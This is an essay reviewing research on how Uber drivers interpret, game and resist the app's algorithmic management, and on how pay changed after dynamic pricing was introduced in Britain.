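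Embracing is the most important addition to the 2017 list. In a panel report by Cameron, Lamers and colleagues from a 2021 workshop, Möhlmann gives loyalty as an example of an organisation-like response. The 2017 list had no place for loyal drivers, because all four of its tactics were ways of coping with the app or getting round it. Switch-offs are hard to classify in the new scheme, because drivers who log off together act collectively like strikers to get a higher price for the next ride, as traders do.

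The 2021 list doesn't include guessing, but Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023) develop a similar idea in *Algorithm Sensemaking*. They argue that drivers' efforts to make sense of the software link the tensions they perceive to how they respond. Their account builds on the work of the organisational theorist Karl Weick and has three parts: focused enactment, selection modes and retention sources. Roughly, Weick held that people act and notice what happens, settle on an explanation, and keep it for next time. The driver who stopped getting UberPOOL requests did much the same, concluding that this was a punishment from Uber and posting the theory on the forum.

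The 2017 paper described guessing as a way for drivers to regain autonomy, but in the 2023 article it also lets them "keep up with algorithmic instructions". The same guess can serve either purpose, since a driver who works out that refusals lead to fewer requests might open a rival app or stop refusing.

Nobody yet knows how much of this guessing drivers do. Xu and Grant plan to develop a questionnaire to measure it, and to test whether workers try harder when they are confident with technology or find the system opaque. In *Algorithm Sensemaking In Digital Labour Platforms*, Ishara Senaratne, Fielt and colleagues (2026) studied how Uber's customers interpret its software, and they say that passengers guess too.

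### What surveys found

Surveys can reach many drivers who never post on a forum. For *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress*, Cram, Wiener and colleagues (2022) surveyed 621 drivers in the United States about two forms of control. Gatekeeping determines who can keep working, for instance by removing drivers with low ratings, while guiding steers drivers through feedback and recommendations. The researchers examined how both relate to technostress, the stress of working with technology, and distinguished demands that drivers found positively challenging from those they found threatening.

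Drivers who reported more of either form of control also reported more of both kinds of stress. Stress was in turn related to whether drivers intended to stay with Uber and whether they used workarounds. These results support the link Möhlmann and Zalmanson drew between control and drivers' tactics. They also suggest that some drivers treat a demanding app as something to get good at, and not only as a burden. But the survey cannot establish what causes what. Drivers who already use workarounds may pay closer attention to the controls they are trying to avoid, and so report more control.

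Cram and colleagues found evidence against the assumption that transparency, one of the remedies Möhlmann and Zalmanson proposed in 2017, softens the effects of threatening stress. That is plausible for some threats, because a driver who knows which rating leads to deactivation still has to stay above it. But transparency could help drivers decide whether a ride is worth taking, even if it does not make them less anxious about losing access to the platform.

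Benlian and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wiener and colleagues, who concluded that workers do not necessarily see algorithmic control as a "bad thing". Wiener and colleagues asked Uber drivers how legitimate they found the control, given its effects on autonomy, fairness and privacy. The drivers' judgements helped explain why some reacted to it differently from others. Both studies had 621 respondents, so the two papers probably analyse the same survey and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

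Neither study tested whether using a workaround made drivers feel freer. To find out, researchers would have to question the same drivers before and after they started using one.

### Resistance or consent

Lindsey Cameron of the University of Pennsylvania doubts that the tactics amount to resistance. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), she divides ride-hailing drivers' behaviour into engagement tactics, in which they generally follow the app's nudges, and deviance tactics, in which they manipulate the information it receives. She argues that both produce consent, by which she means active and enthusiastic participation that serves the company's interests.

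In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, Cameron says a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Each interaction offers a choice that is "small" but "very real". Some drivers follow every suggestion in the hope that it will pay. Others turn the app on and off, or decline several rides in a row, to push up surge prices. Both groups feel they are making their own decisions, and both stay online, which is one of the company's main aims. Cameron calls this work a "good bad job" because workers find it attractive in ways that hide its structural problems.

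Cameron had driven part-time for three years and interviewed 63 drivers for an earlier study. She disliked driving in heavy traffic and told Knowledge at Wharton she was surprised that many drivers enjoyed it. In the panel report she explains that drivers turned the job into one of two games. Some pursued high ratings by offering passengers gifts and extra services. Others limited what they did for passengers and tried to earn as much as possible for their time, using records they kept outside the app. The first group tended to feel friendly towards the work and the second adversarial, but both were absorbed in trying to win.

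Cameron's findings conflict with the 2017 paper less than they first seem to. Möhlmann and Zalmanson were concerned with how autonomous drivers feel, and Cameron agrees that deviance makes drivers see themselves as "skillful agents". She disputes whether the company loses anything from that deviance, which depends on the tactic. A driver who declines rides while waiting for a surge is still available to Uber, unlike one who takes a Lyft passenger. A driver who logs off after the first UberPOOL passenger prevents Uber from adding others to the ride. Cameron's argument is therefore stronger for gaming that keeps drivers online than for switching apps or refusing shared rides.

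Feeling skilful may also differ from feeling autonomous. In Benlian and colleagues' report, Hanna Krasnova applies self-determination theory, which treats autonomy (making choices that fit one's own values) and competence (a sense of mastery) as separate psychological needs. A driver who has learned to predict surges might gain competence but no more say over the terms of the work. If so, some of what Möhlmann and Zalmanson describe as regained autonomy could be pride in outwitting the app.

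Research on food delivery also suggests that workers' tricks can help the platform. Cini (2025), in *Misbehaving for Deliveroo*, argues that couriers' digital manipulation boosts the company's business. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers of food and grocery delivery platforms. They describe a cycle in which platforms notice what workers are doing, interpret it and act on it. A workaround can therefore show managers where their system is weak. Delivery differs from ride-hailing in many ways, but the interviews add managers' accounts, which studies of workers alone lack.

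Other researchers still regard similar behaviour as resistance. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*, Emma McDaid describes acts that range from subtle defiance to direct subversion and attributes them to drivers' need to reclaim autonomy in "a job they are striving to endure". In the 2023 study behind the article, McDaid, Andon and Free report that drivers endure the platform's control, subvert it or leave. Their examples of subversion, such as rejecting rides and gaming surge prices, are close to Cameron's examples of deviance. McDaid and Cameron thus differ largely over what the behaviour means, with McDaid emphasising what drivers are trying to do and Cameron what their efforts achieve for the company.

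The app may also limit when drivers can resist. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, compared two platforms and found that workers could resist before, during and after a job, but had less room to do so at each stage. The tactics in the 2017 paper fit this pattern. Drivers ignored a request, chose another app or logged off, mostly before a passenger got in. After that, they had to follow a route and protect their rating.

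Shared guesses about the algorithm may spur some drivers to act, as Möhlmann and Zalmanson thought, but opacity can also discourage resistance, especially among workers who cannot risk losing income. Rahman's own 2021 study, which *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarises, looked at workers whose platform did not explain how it evaluated them. Some experimented to find out what worked and others became more cautious, depending partly on how successful they had been and how much they needed the income. Their reactions were mainly defensive, and the uncertainty made it harder for them to coordinate.

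### Algoactivism in a million posts

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, by Jiang, Wiener, Benlian and Adam, shows why the same tactics do not work for every Uber driver. It examines algoactivism, a term for workers' resistance to algorithmic management that covers individual workarounds, organising and lawsuits. The researchers collected 977,833 posts written on UberPeople.net between January 2015 and August 2021, nearly a thousand times as many as the 2017 study used.

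The researchers read only a small part of this material closely. They first removed duplicates and 541,859 posts that contained a "Click to expand" link, which usually marked short replies. They then kept posts that contained at least one word about algorithmic management, such as "surge", and one about resistance, such as "strike". This left 21,047 posts, about 2% of the original collection. A computer program sorted them into 150 topics and a leftover group of 9,566 posts that fitted none. The researchers judged 113 of these groups relevant and interpreted each from its keywords and three representative posts.

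The researchers chose posts that mentioned resistance, so the 2% figure does not estimate how common resistance is. Their method is better for finding the range of tactics than for testing the 2017 claim that drivers echo one another's stories and then act, because removing short replies removes much of the echoing.

The researchers also conducted 22 interviews with 18 drivers in the United States and showed their early results to a panel of 15 drivers. To follow changes in the app, they used 167 videos from drivers' YouTube channels and 275 of Uber's release notes from 2016 to 2023. Following the app over time is a major advantage over the 2017 study, which described drivers' tactics at one point in time and provided little evidence of how long they lasted.

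In the posts and interviews, drivers described tactics beyond the original four. Some repeatedly switched off the destination filter, which sends a driver rides in a chosen direction, just before arriving, so that the trip would not count towards the filter's limit of two a day. One driver wrote about faking a phone's location to make the route look longer and overcharge Uber. Another described hiding from passengers for five minutes to collect a cancellation fee. Drivers also joined lawsuits, and one interviewee was helping to gather drivers' data through an app built by a drivers' cooperative.

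These tactics probably don't all restore autonomy. Reusing the destination filter gives drivers more say over where they work. Hiding from a passenger earns them a few dollars at the passenger's expense but doesn't change their control over the work.

Jiang and colleagues sorted drivers' practices into self-optimising, distancing and confronting, which have different aims and last for different lengths of time. They also found that drivers had unequal access to these practices. To use one, drivers may need to know how the software works, have other ways to earn money or be able to make themselves heard. The 2017 paper listed switching to a rival app as something drivers did, but they can do this only where that app has enough passengers.

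One interviewee, who drove full-time from 2015 to 2021, illustrates how a tactic can gain and lose value. At first he did not mind that Uber hid destinations, because fares were high enough. When fares fell, he looked for advice from drivers who were still doing well. They would not discuss their methods on the open forum because they believed companies were reading it, so he had to join private groups. There he learned to go to an area where a surge was likely and turn on the app only when he arrived. His earnings improved for a while.

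Then Uber changed the system. He found he could not sign on, or the surge did not appear. He said such methods worked only "until the algorithm adjusts". He looked for new ones, found none that paid, trained for another job and stopped driving.

His account also matters for judging the 2017 evidence. If drivers kept their best methods for private groups, a study of a public forum would mostly find methods that were already widely known or that drivers did not mind Uber seeing. The study could therefore make drivers look less effective than they were. The same habit might also explain why the London driver who called for a switch-off was so relaxed about Uber finding out.

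### Pay and the app since 2017

Uber has changed some of the rules that drivers complained about. In July 2022 it announced that drivers in most of the United States would see the fare and destination before accepting a ride. They can now judge whether a ride is worth taking, but they still do not know how Uber arrived at the offer. The penalty for refusing rides may have weakened too. One forum member in Jiang and colleagues' study wrote that drivers with a low acceptance rate would get "intimidating emails" but probably keep their accounts, unless Uber had another complaint against them.

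Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain in 2023, which sets fares and drivers' pay in real time. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* compares 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after the change. Afterwards, drivers earned less and waited longer for jobs, their pay was harder to predict, and the gap between better-paid and worse-paid drivers grew. Average hourly pay fell about 14% after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06, according to Morning Star's *Uber's dynamic pricing slashes driver wages, study finds*. Those figures do not deduct fuel, insurance and other costs. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported that Uber rejected the study.

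The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. A comparison over time also cannot fully separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes, such as a rise in the number of drivers. But the trip records show what drivers were paid, which interviews and forum posts cannot establish reliably. The study does not measure autonomy or tactics. If these drivers used workarounds, their average pay still fell.

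Dynamic pricing could also make switch-offs less rewarding. Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare in Britain, but now takes 50% or more on some trips. If a switch-off raises a fare from £20 to £30, the driver's pay rises from £15 to £22.50 under the fixed 25% commission. But if Uber takes half of the higher fare, the driver still gets £15 and the extra £10 goes to Uber.

Drivers have meanwhile found a more reliable alternative to guessing. The 258 drivers obtained their trip records under data-protection law, and researchers at the University of Oxford analysed them with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get such data. Pooling records from several hundred drivers lets them check whether Uber's share has risen, which a single driver can easily misjudge.
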